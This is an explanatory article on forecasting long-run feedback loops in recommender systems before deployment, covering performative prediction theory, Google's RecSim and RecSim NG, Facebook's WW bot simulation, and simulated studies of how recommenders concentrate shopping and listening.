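# Simulation-based testing of long-run feedback effects before deployment

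## What is a long-run feedback effect, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A long-run feedback effect is a change that an AI system causes in its users, or in the data they produce, and that later returns to the system as input. Video recommenders are the usual example. Developers train a recommender on records of what viewers watched. Suppose it slightly favours short clips over documentaries because clips get more clicks. Viewers who are shown mostly clips watch mostly clips, and after some months some of them lose the habit of watching anything longer. When the developers retrain the recommender on those months of viewing, the records contain more clips than before, so the recommender favours clips more strongly and the next records contain even more of them.

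Such a cycle, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs or training data, is called a feedback loop. It is hard to catch because the recommender fits its data well at each retraining, so no single step looks like a mistake. Since the change may take months to show, some researchers try to forecast it before release by running the system with simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. They do this extra work because simpler tests miss the effect.

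### Induced drift and outside drift

What people watch also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the recommender. They watch more football during a World Cup and more cartoons during school holidays. Changes like these, which would have happened without the system, are called outside drift, while changes in a system's inputs that the system itself causes are called induced drift. Developers cannot tell the two apart from the records alone. If the share of clips in the records climbs from 40 to 50 per cent over December, the cause could be the holidays or the recommender. To find out, the developers would need records of the same December under a different policy (the rule by which the system chooses what to recommend), and they have those only if they kept some viewers on another policy.

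The standard remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data. Retraining lets a model catch up with a target that would have moved anyway, but if the model itself caused the drift, each retrained version moves the target again.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) takes a published list of applications where drift is a known problem and marks those where the system's own predictions are a natural cause. One is fraud detection, because fraudsters adapt to the detector. Another is crime forecasting, because police send more patrols to the places the forecast marks, which deters crime there and changes the next round of crime data. The paper's opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can thus help bring about the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. According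 to a later overview, also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), this effect often appears in machine learning as a shift in the data, with no indication of its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect the model's own share of the drift in a running stream of data.

### Replay, short trials and closed-loop simulation

Replay is a quick way to test a new recommender on recorded inputs. Developers hide part of the old viewing records, have the new recommender predict the hidden part, and score the predictions. This exposes no viewers to the new system and works well enough for comparing how accurately two algorithms predict known behaviour. But recorded inputs do not change in response to what the new system recommends. If the old policy never offered a certain viewer an hour-long documentary on a weekday evening,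 the records cannot show what that viewer would have done with one, let alone what the viewer's tastes would be after a year of such offers. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), which introduced a Google simulator of that name, describes the same problem with MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of film ratings. Such data do not easily support long-term predictions about a policy very different from the one that produced them, because many of the factors behind people's choices were not recorded.

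Statisticians can partly correct for this problem if the old policy made some of its choices at random. They pick out the occasions on which it happened to choose as the new policy would have, and give those occasions extra weight. This can work well for a single choice, but it fails over a long run. If the two policies agree one time in ten, they agree on ten choices in a row about once in ten billion sequences, and a change of taste may take hundreds of choices to build up.

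A randomised trial, or A/B test, gives some viewers the new policy and leaves the rest on the old one. It records how real people respond to real recommendations. Outside drift, such as a change in viewing in December, affects both groups alike and drops out of the comparison, which is a considerable strength. But a trial is limited by its horizon, the length of time over which it follows effects. A two-week trial cannot show a loss of habit that takes six months. Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, describe an online shop that starts to recommend its high-margin goods. Customers buy more of them at first, but after repeated disappointments they lose trust in the recommendations or in the shop. A short trial could easily end after purchases rise but before trust falls.

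If one viewer in a hundred takes part in the trial, 99 per cent of the records for the next retraining still come from viewers on the old policy, so the trial never shows what the recommender becomes once it learns mainly from people it has influenced. Companies have run live experiments lasting months, but Adomavicius and colleagues warn that long field experiments may be prohibitively expensive and that it can be hard to control for confounding factors, such as users' own strategies for choosing what to consume. A live trial also exposes real people to whatever effect the developers are worried about.

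In a closed-loop simulation, simulated users replace the viewers. They respond to what the system offers, and their tastes can change as a result. The developers can retrain the system on the simulated records and run it again, simulating years of viewing in far less time. However, the simulation is less closely tied to how real people behave. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, places the methods on a spectrum that runs from existing data through resampled and synthetic data to full simulation. Each step gives the experimenter more control but a weaker connection to observed behaviour. Ekstrand also notes that scoring on old data, as replay does, is already a kind of simulation, since it uses past behaviour to stand in for how users would respond. Replay therefore also relies on an assumption about users, namely that they would have done the same thing whatever the recommender showed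 them.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues described the loop mathematically, using θ (theta) for the numbers that define a deployed model. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, and developers look for the θ with the lowest average loss, where loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when decisions follow θ. The model is therefore judged by its average loss on D(θ), called its performative risk, rather than its loss on data from before its release. To retrain the model, the developers deploy θ₀, collect data from D(θ₀), fit θ₁ to those data, deploy θ₁, and repeat.

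A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it itself brings about. Formally, θ* is stable when no other θ has a lower average loss on D(θ*). Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so the loop has come to rest. Whether it ever does so depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon), the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models lie a distance d apart, their data distributions lie at most εd apart. The measure here is the earth mover's distance: the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
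- β (beta), the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or a data point changes.
- γ (gamma), the strong convexity, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward. With a large γ the loss is a steep bowl with one clear lowest point.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which shifts the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss is convex with curvature of at least γ, this shift moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below one when ε is below γ/β, so the gap shrinks every round and all starting models converge to the same point.

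Without these conditions the guarantee no longer holds, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never settles. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining flips the prediction between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A traffic forecast would behave like this if every driver avoided the road it marked as jammed.

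### A worked example

Suppose a recommender forecasts that the average viewer will watch θ minutes of clips per day, and it serves clips to match the forecast. The average is 10 minutes before release and 10 + εθ minutes after, so each minute of forecast adds ε minutes of viewing. Retraining minimises the squared error, which sets θ to the latest average. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the threshold γ/β is 1.

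| Retrainings so far | θ, if ε = 0.5 | Average after deployment | Error | θ, if ε = 1.2 | Average after deployment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 36.4 | 53.68 | 17.28 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 | 53.68 | 74.416 | 20.736 |

With ε = 0.5 the error halves each round and θ approaches 20, the stable point, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20 again. Viewers end up watching twice as many minutes of clips as before release, and a developer who checks the final model against current data finds nothing wrong with it. With ε = 1.2 the error grows by a fifth each round and θ runs away. (A real viewer has only so many hours in the day, so the growth would stop somewhere, but the formula contains no brake.)

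In replay, the first model has zero error, because its forecast of 10 matches the average of the old records. The replay error is zero whether ε is 0.5 or 1.2, but the error after deployment is 5 when ε is 0.5 and 12 when ε is 1.2. More old records of the same kind would not help, because they all date from before the recommender's release and ε describes what happens when the model changes.

An A/B test would detect some of the error, and how much depends on how quickly viewers respond. Suppose ε is 0.5 and viewers' habits close a tenth of the remaining distance to the new average each week. After two weeks the average is 10.95 minutes, on its way to 15, so the trial shows an error of 0.95, less than a fifth of the eventual 5. A closed-loop simulation can reproduce the whole table if its simulated viewers respond with the right ε. If their habits never change, ε is zero, the average stays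 at 10, and the simulation shows no error, just as replay does.

The outcome therefore depends largely on ε, and the theorem provides no way of finding it. Perdomo and colleagues ran an experiment with 18,357 real credit records, in which simulated loan applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. The size of each adjustment was ε times the weight that the bank's classifier gave to the feature. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when it was large. The researchers chose the values of ε themselves, so the experiment contains no evidence about what ε would be for actual loan applicants. It does suggest that the theoretical limit is cautious. In a variant where the bank takes one small training step per round, the process also settled for small ε, even though none of the values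 tested met the limit for that variant.

### What stability leaves out

Convergence spares a developer further retraining, but the loop may still settle somewhere undesirable, even by the developer's own measure. Another example from Perdomo and colleagues concerns a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With plausible numbers in their formulas (a built-in bias of 0.2 and an ε of 0.2), a model that ignores feedback sets θ to 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, and performative risk is lowest at about 0.33. Risk is lowest there because a bolder prediction biases the coin more, which makes it easier to predict. This is a worry for recommenders, because if the loss measures only predictive error, a model can lower it by making its viewers more predictable.

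Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points lie close to the best model when ε is small relative to γ and the loss is not too sensitive to changes in the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between half the threshold and the threshold. The theorem also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which most neural networks lack. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of the field, also reports stability results for neural networks and a version of retraining that penalizes large changes from one model to the next.

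A different simplification matters more for long-run effects. The map from θ to D(θ) is fixed and has no memory, so the same model deployed in two different years must produce the same data. This leaves out both outside drift and habits, so a viewer who has spent a year on clips would respond the same way as one who has just arrived. The two-week trial above needed an extra assumption about how fast viewing changes because the basic framework doesn't include one. Mladenov and Hsu point to research in which policy changes had cumulative effects on users, and forecasting such effects requires tracking how each simulated person changes over time.

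Some developers may soon have a legal duty to address feedback effects. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any such feedback loops. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither category includes ordinary video recommenders, and the article does not prescribe simulation or any other particular test.

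## How does a simulator such as RecSim work?

Performative prediction represents all users together as a single map from a model to the data that results from deploying it. A simulator replaces that map with separate rules for how individual users choose and how they change. Google's RecSim is a toolkit for writing these rules. A researcher decides what the simulated users are like, what they can watch or read, and how it affects them, then connects a recommender and runs the simulation. The results depend heavily on these decisions, so it is important to know which part of the program contains each assumption.

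### The parts

RecSim separates the recommender from its environment, which consists of the simulated users and the items on offer. *RecSim* (Hsu et al., 2019) calls every item a document, whether it is an article, a song or a video. The document model draws the available documents at random from a distribution that the researcher sets, and gives each one features such as topic, length, popularity and quality. The user model draws the users in a similar way. A user's features at one moment make up the user state, which may include interests, satisfaction and the time left for watching.

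The choice model decides how a user responds to a slate, which is a set of documents recommended together. A common choice model is the multinomial logit. It gives each document a score for how well it suits the user, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and makes the chance of each choice proportional to the result. Suppose a user's interest is 0.8 in football and −0.2 in cooking, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the slate holds one video of each. The weights are about 2.23 and 0.82, so the user picks football 73 per cent of the time and cooking 27 per cent. (In some newer simulators a language model makes the choice instead.)

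After the user watches something, the transition model changes the user's state. Their interest in the topic and their satisfaction may each rise or fall. In one of RecSim's environments, each user starts a session with a fixed budget of time. Each document the user watches reduces the budget by its length, minus a bonus that grows with how much the user liked it, so good recommendations lengthen the session.

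The choice and transition models can use different information. In that same environment, users can tell a document's topic before they choose it but discover its quality only afterwards, when it affects how their state changes. A recommender that learns only from clicks would therefore count a video as a success even if users clicked on it for its attractive topic and its poor content left them worse off.

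The transition model matters most for long-run effects. RecSim lets researchers leave it empty, and then the simulated users never change. Such a simulation is still closed-loop, but it cannot show users losing a habit or changing their tastes. Other simulators, such as T-RECS, have similar parts with different rules.

### One round of the simulation

RecSim's program runs through six steps for each recommendation:

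1. The simulator collects the user's full state from the user model and a set of candidate documents from the document model.
2. It passes the candidates to the recommender, along with the observable part of the user's state.
3. The recommender applies its policy and returns a slate, for example by scoring all the candidates and keeping the top few.
4. The simulator passes the slate to the choice model, this time with the user's full state, hidden features included.
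5. The choice model generates a response, such as a click or a viewing time.
6. The simulator sends the response to the user model, which updates the user's state, and to the recommender, which may update its policy.

The cycle repeats until the session ends, for instance when the user runs out of time. The sixth step creates the feedback loop, since both the user and the recommender may have changed by the next round. RecSim can also save every simulated interaction. Researchers can then train a new recommender on an old one's records and run it on simulated users, much as a company retrains on its own logs.

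The recommender receives only part of this information: the documents' observable features, whatever the researcher has made visible about the user (age group, perhaps), and the user's past responses. Like a live recommender, it can estimate hidden features such as satisfaction only from behaviour. The researcher, however, can read every variable at every step, and so can see if satisfaction falls for months while clicks hold steady. A live system's logs may contain no sign of such a fall.

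### The probability of a trajectory

The same process can be written as one formula. A trajectory is the full record of a run: the slates A, the user's choices c and the observations o that the recommender receives. With the factors in the order in which the events happen, and with "|" meaning "given", its probability is:

p(o, c, A) = Σ p(z₀) p(A₀) p(c₀ | A₀, z₀) × Π p(Dₜ) p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) p(oₜ | zₜ)

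The product Π runs over the steps t = 1 to N. The terms are:

- p(z₀) is the chance that the user starts in state z₀, and comes from the user model. The next two terms cover the opening slate and the user's response to it.
- p(Dₜ) is the chance that the documents Dₜ are available at step t, and comes from the document model.
- p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) is the recommender's policy. It depends on the available documents and on Hₜ₋₁, the history of everything the recommender has observed so far.
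- p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) is the choice model. The choice depends on the slate and on the user's state just before it.
- p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) is the transition model. The new state depends on the old state, the slate and the choice.
- p(oₜ | zₜ) determines how much of the new state the recommender can observe.
- Σ adds up all the possible sequences of user states z, because many different hidden histories could lie behind the same observed behaviour.

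The policy term does not include the user's state z because the recommender cannot observe it. The formula also contains the feedback loop. A slate Aₜ helps determine the state zₜ, which influences the next choice cₜ₊₁. That choice enters the history and so influences the slate Aₜ₊₂.

The formula can represent drift that the recommender doesn't cause. To simulate a World Cup, for example, a researcher can put more football into p(Dₜ), or write a transition model in which interest in football rises for a month whatever the recommender does. Running the same policy with and without the World Cup separates this outside drift from the drift the recommender causes. A company cannot make the same comparison in production, because it cannot repeat a real December with and without an outside event.

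Each assumption has its own term, so researchers can also change one and keep the rest. Ie and colleagues describe a study of a method called SlateQ, using simulated users whose interests shift with exposure to topics, some of higher quality than others. A recommender that planned ahead achieved more engagement than one that optimized for the next click, and it kept an advantage when the simulated users followed a different choice model from the one built into the recommender. Part of the gain came from moving users' interests towards the high-quality topics. This induced drift looks benign because the researchers had decided which topics were good.

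### Discovering hidden interests

Another of RecSim's case studies concerns how well different recommenders discover what a user likes. The recommender offers one document at a time, and the chance of a click depends on the user's hidden interest in the topic and on the document's quality. In the high-affinity setting interest counts for more than quality, and in the low-affinity setting the two count about equally. Ie and colleagues compared five recommenders by the share of recommendations that users clicked:

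| Recommender | Low affinity | High affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Tabular Q-learning | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Full-slate Q-learning | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

The greedy recommender has an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the choice model and the distribution of users' interests. But it treats every user as average and picks whatever the average user would be most likely to click. The two Q-learning recommenders learn by trial and error which recommendations lead to the most clicks over a whole session. UCB1 keeps a click rate for each topic and adds a bonus for topics it has rarely tried, so it tries many topics at first and then concentrates on those with the highest click rates.

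UCB1 earned 43 per cent more clicks than the greedy recommender in the high-affinity setting, but only 2 per cent more in the low-affinity setting. Exploration is useful when people's tastes differ strongly. Replay could hardly have measured this, because UCB1 gains by offering topics that an older recommender may never have tried with that user. Users' interests never change in this study, so it measures how fast a recommender can learn them, but not whether the recommender changes them.

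### Chocolate and kale

The environment most relevant to long-run feedback has two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction over time, while "kale" earns less engagement at first but raises satisfaction. Satisfaction is a hidden number between 0 and 1, and more satisfied users engage more with any content. In RecSim's version, each document can lie anywhere between pure chocolate and pure kale.

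In a simplified version with invented numbers, satisfaction s starts at 0.5. Each week on chocolate moves it 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards 0, and each week on kale moves it 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards 1. Weekly engagement is 10s for chocolate and 8s for kale.

| Week | s on chocolate | Engagement | s on kale | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
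| 4 | 0.48 | 4.80 | 0.52 | 4.16 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 4.43 | 0.56 | 4.45 |
| 26 | 0.39 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 4.92 |
| 52 | 0.30 | 2.96 | 0.70 | 5.63 |

At week 4 the chocolate policy leads by about 15 per cent, so a company that compared the averages after a four-week trial would release it. The kale policy overtakes it near week 12. By about week 23 kale has also caught up in total engagement, and after a year its weekly engagement is nearly twice that of chocolate.

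In the four-week trial, engagement on chocolate falls by about 0.05 a week, while engagement on kale rises by about 0.04. With enough users, a careful analyst could distinguish these trends from noise. But to extend them to a full year, the analyst needs a transition model, which is an assumption about how satisfaction keeps changing. If satisfaction closed half a per cent of the distance each week, kale would overtake chocolate near week 24, and at 2 per cent it would do so by week 6. The simulation turns a weekly rate into a yearly forecast, but the analyst has to get that rate from another source.

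The original model comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019). Satisfaction, s, depends on a running total, p. At each recommendation, p first shrinks by a tenth, then kale adds 1 or chocolate subtracts 1. Satisfaction is 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p)), an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when p is zero. Engagement averages 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale, with random noise around those averages.

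These values give chocolate a much larger immediate advantage than in the simplified version, since a new user gives it 4 units of engagement and kale only 1. Yet a user who is recommended only chocolate ends up giving about 0.6 units per recommendation, while one who is recommended only kale ends up giving about 1.8. Mixtures do better than either. If the recommender keeps repeating two recommendations of kale and one of chocolate, engagement averages about 2.9. Mladenov and colleagues likewise found that kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low and chocolate is better when satisfaction is above a certain level.

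Satisfaction hovers around 0.7 on the two-to-one mixture but climbs to 0.92 on pure kale. A recommender that maximises engagement would therefore not choose the diet that leaves users most satisfied, even if it plans far ahead. It would recommend kale to raise satisfaction, then chocolate to increase engagement, which lowers satisfaction again. A longer horizon corrects the mistake of judging too early, but the recommender still maximises engagement.

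Mladenov and colleagues built the model to study why recommenders have trouble learning long-run effects. A policy's influence on users may build up over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions, and the lasting effect of any single recommendation is tiny compared with the immediate difference between chocolate and kale. When they added noise to the recommender's estimate of satisfaction, the long-run values of the two actions became almost impossible to tell apart over a wide range.

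Their remedy was to make the recommender repeat each action several times in a row. Five helpings of chocolate change satisfaction more than one does, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. In some settings, this almost doubled the learned policy's engagement. A gentler alternative, which penalized the recommender for switching actions, brought smaller gains, and too large a penalty made the policy worse than having no penalty.

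The slowness has some basis in live systems. Mladenov and colleagues cite advertising experiments in which the number and quality of adverts gradually changed how readily users clicked over months, and a YouTube experiment where more varied recommendations led to similarly slow and lasting changes in engagement. They chose the S-shaped curve partly because those measurements and older psychological work on learning show similar curves. But they describe the model as deliberately stylised, and its numbers are not measurements of anyone's satisfaction.

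### What RecSim is for

Ie and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They did not set out to build a "perfect" simulator, do not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it, and advise against using the supplied environments as general benchmarks. They intend it for narrower tests, in which a researcher picks one aspect of user behaviour, such as slow changes in satisfaction, and checks whether a learning algorithm can cope with it. Companies can then discard weak algorithms early and expose fewer real users to them.

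Forecasting what a particular recommender will do to its actual users is a more ambitious use, and it needs a user model that resembles those users. Ie and colleagues planned to fit user models to logs from live products, but they presented this mainly as a way to direct research towards realistic problems, and less as a way to close the sim-to-real gap (the difference between behaviour in a simulation and in the real setting).

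RecSim's first version also treats users as independent. It simulates them one after another, and although the recommender can apply what it has learned from one user to the next, nothing it does with one user changes another user's state. This version therefore can't model a fashion that spreads among friends. The supplied case studies also have no creators who make more of whatever gets clicks, although creators' responses could plausibly strengthen a feedback loop. In December 2019 RecSim's developers added templates for environments with several users, which researchers still had to fill in.

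Google does not officially support RecSim, and its development appears to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, dates the last change to the code to 3 January 2022. The code remains public, so anyone can still run or adapt it.

### RecSim NG

In a 2021 white paper, Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues describe RecSim NG ("next generation"), Google's rebuilt version of the simulator. A researcher using it describes each kind of actor once, as an "entity" with "behaviours" such as choosing or changing state, and then writes a "story" that specifies how the actors affect one another. The same simulation can include users, creators, advertisers and the recommender.

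The main demonstration of this has 2,000 users, 80 content providers and 400 new items in each of 300 periods. Every provider makes items around its own favourite subject, and makes more of them when its recent items have attracted more engagement. One recommender always offers users the items closest to their interests. Providers that happen to do well early then produce more, which brings them still more engagement, while less popular ones cut back. The range of content narrows, and users with unusual tastes find less that suits them.

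A second recommender boosts providers whose engagement is below average. It sometimes recommends a slightly worse match today to keep a provider active. Averaged over 40 runs, the total benefit to users was 161.34 with the boost and 130.77 without it, a gain of 23 per cent. When the researchers raised the limit on the boost further, the benefit fell again because users received too much content far from their interests.

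In this model, users' interests never change and the recommender can observe them perfectly, which Mladenov and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat unrealistic. All the harm comes through the providers, so a simulation with only users and a recommender, like the first RecSim's case studies, would have rated the simple matching policy as the best available. *Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier version in which users' interests were hidden and niche providers could effectively drop out, pushing their audiences towards mainstream content that suited them less.

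RecSim NG can also learn a simulation's parameters from data, which bears on the problem that performative prediction left open: how strongly do users respond? One of its example user models contains the following rule for a user's interests S after an item with features F and quality q:

new S = S + λq(F − S) + noise

The user's interests move towards a good item and away from a bad one (where q is negative). The parameter λ (lambda) sets how far they move. With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and ignoring the noise, a user's interest in a topic rises from 0.2 to 0.24 after they watch an item with a value of 1.0 on that topic. Like ε in the earlier example, λ measures how strongly the system's output changes its later input, but for one user at a time.

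To estimate such a parameter, the researcher feeds in recorded behaviour and uses a formula like the one for RecSim's trajectories. The program computes how probable the records would be under one value of λ, adjusts λ to make them more probable, and repeats. Because the records contain clicks and viewing times but no interests or satisfaction, RecSim NG alternates between sampling hidden states that could plausibly explain the behaviour under the current parameters and improving the parameters given those states. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) describes the inference of hidden states as running the model in reverse, from clicks back to the most likely satisfaction.

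Mladenov and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user had fixed hidden interests and a satisfaction level that rose when the best recommendation improved on the previous one and fell when it got worse. Very dissatisfied users almost stopped choosing anything. The method recovered each user's interests and sensitivity to these changes. The task was easier than it would be with real users, because the method received the satisfaction levels as data and the simulated users followed known rules. No one knows the right form of the transition model for real users. A problem that hampers replay also applies here, because if the old recommender rarely offered anything unusual, its records may fit many values of λ about equally well.

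The stated aims changed somewhat between the two versions. Mladenov and Hsu wrote in 2021 that a simulator can become faithful enough to bridge the gap to reality only if it is calibrated to observed data, and the white paper mentions that RecSim NG might generate training data for live recommenders. Its main purpose, though, was still to compare methods on chosen phenomena. Development was even less active than for its predecessor. Ecosyste.ms' *RecSim NG* page dates the last code change to 26 April 2022 and lists only 11 recorded updates in total. Google does not officially support it either.

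### Facebook's WW

RecSim and RecSim NG simulate both the platform and its users, while Facebook's engineers kept the real platform and simulated only the users. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, call the second approach web-enabled simulation, and Facebook's system is named WW. Its bots are test accounts that send messages and friend requests through the company's production code, which has hundreds of millions of lines. The bots call that code directly instead of clicking through the app, and a layer of restrictions keeps them away from real users.

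The same layer, which Ahlgren and colleagues call the mechanism, can also change what the bots are able to do. Engineers considering a new privacy restriction can impose it on the bots first and compare the results with those of unrestricted bots, without rewriting the platform. In one use, meant to hinder scammers, engineers trained a scammer bot by rewarding it for finding suitable targets, wrote fixed rules for the bots that played the targets, and searched for changes to the mechanism that made the scammer's task harder.

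Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which is how much of the real platform a simulation uses, from end-user realism, which is how closely the bots behave like people. WW has a lot of platform realism and often needs little end-user realism. For example, engineers could find certain faults in Facebook's Messenger app just by having bots message one another and watching for a drop in the number of messages sent. For forecasting long-run feedback, end-user realism matters more than platform realism. Real code helps if the effect depends on details of ranking or notifications that a simplified platform would miss, but a change in people's tastes will appear only if the bots' tastes can change in a realistic way.

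Running real code also limits WW's speed. WW's clock can run faster than real time, so a simulation may finish far sooner than a live trial, but it can never run faster than the underlying platform. Bots that act too quickly may also cause timing errors that ordinary use would not. A simulated year therefore takes longer to run in WW than in a simplified model such as chocolate and kale.

Ahlgren and colleagues listed predicting real-world outcomes as an open problem for this kind of simulation. A later paper about WW, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, still listed verifying and validating the simulation's results as a research challenge.

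Unlike Google's two simulators, WW remained in active use for years, mainly as a tool for testing software. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes how test accounts in WW build up friends, posts and messages by interacting with one another. Across five versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, automated tests that used these accounts found on average 115 per cent more faults than tests that used empty new accounts.

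More than 21,000 employees had also taken over a test account in the Test Universe, a permanent simulated community whose members produce new content every day. Alshahwan and colleagues use these populations to find faults and to let staff try features by hand, not to forecast how real users' habits will change.

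## What have such simulations predicted?

Researchers have used RecSim and RecSim NG mainly to compare algorithms. Others have written smaller simulators, each to forecast one long-run effect, such as what shoppers end up buying, how viewers' tastes shift, who can borrow money, or how accurate a hospital's warning system remains. In most of these studies, the researchers chose the rule for how people respond, so part of the result may follow from that rule alone.

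### Two years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of online shopping and music listening to find out whether recommenders narrow what people consume. They started with the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers, covering 1,448 items such as coffee and electrical outlets, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They trained and tested eight recommenders on the first six months of these records. Then they simulated the next 24 months, retraining each recommender at the end of every month on the growing record of simulated choices.

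On each simulated day, a user makes as many choices as the real person made on that date. The adoption rate is the chance that, for a given choice, the user picks from the recommender's top 20 items rather than from a personal list. That list is 40 per cent items popular with everyone, 40 per cent the user's own past favourites, and 20 per cent random items new to the user. The team ran the simulation with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

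They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item is chosen equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all choices fall on a few items. The collective Gini is calculated from everyone's choices combined. With SpectralCF, a recommender that uses large-scale patterns in who bought what, the collective Gini for Amazon after 24 months was 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 and 0.95 at an adoption rate of 1. Coffee had 36 per cent more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86 per cent fewer. Under SpectralCF and two other recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. The collective Gini changed much less on Last.fm.

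The two SpectralCF figures come from the same customers, over the same months and with the same number of purchases, so within the simulation the recommender caused the difference. It is less clear that the feedback loop caused it. Before the simulation started, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 per cent of the Amazon items, or about 25 of the 1,448. The three recommenders with the steepest rise in concentration (SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR) also had the lowest coverage, all below 8 per cent, while the other five covered between 39 and 71 per cent. If everyone picks from the same two dozen items, purchases will concentrate even if nobody retrains the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues do not report a run without retraining, which would have separated the loop's effect from that of the narrow lists. On this evidence, developers could have got a fair indication of the risk by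 counting the recommended items before running any simulation.

### Why individual diversity fell

Barlacchi and colleagues' second main result is that individual users' choices became less diverse. They measured this with the individual Gini, which is higher when one person's choices fall more unevenly across the items that person has chosen. It rose throughout the 24 months, in both datasets and at every adoption rate.

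Four months earlier, the same team had reported an apparently opposite result in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). At the end of a similar simulation of Amazon shopping, the individual Gini was 11 to 35 per cent lower with full adoption than with none, and they concluded that the feedback loop makes individual purchases more diverse. In 2026 they called this kind of increase illusory, because diversity declines over time when the adoption rate is held fixed.

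But the adoption rates include zero, at which no user follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused the decline there. Since the curves climb in much the same way at every adoption rate, the recommender may not be the main cause at the other rates either.

One likely cause is the user model. Simulated users draw 40 per cent of their personal list from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from already popular items, and the simulator updates both lists every month. The researchers thus built another feedback loop into the users, because an item that a user happens to choose a few times is then more likely to come up again.

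The counting method may also contribute. Barlacchi and colleagues compute the Gini from a user's consumption history and mention no monthly reset, so the counts seem to accumulate. Suppose a shopper buys coffee and one new item every month, and never buys any of the new items again. After n months the counts are n for coffee and 1 for each of n other items, which gives a Gini of (n − 1)/(2n + 2). The Gini rises by almost a third, from 0.36 after the six months of real records to 0.47 after the 24 simulated months that follow, even though the shopper's habits don't change.

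Comparing different adoption rates in the same month, as in an A/B test, isolates the recommender's effect, because the built-in habits and the accumulating counts affect both sides. By this standard, the 2025 reading was better. In the simulation, recommendations made individual consumption much more even on Last.fm and slightly more even on Amazon.

The Gini can fall without listeners playing a broader range of artists. A listener who plays 20 artists equally often has a lower Gini than one who plays 200 at varying rates. Barlacchi and colleagues noticed this with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where the Gini fell mainly because listeners spread their attention differently among artists they already knew. The comparison also depends on how closely users follow their habits when they ignore the recommender, which the researchers set by hand.

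Both datasets record what these people actually bought and played during the simulated months. The team used those records to set the number of choices per day but did not compare the simulated choices with the real ones. A comparison could have shown whether real shoppers' purchases were becoming more concentrated roughly as fast as in the simulation, though it would have been an imperfect test because Amazon's own recommender presumably influenced the real purchases to an unknown degree. In 2025 the team wrote that the framework still needed validation against long-term observations or experiments, but noted that their results agreed with a field experiment on sales diversity.

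### Learning from records how tastes change

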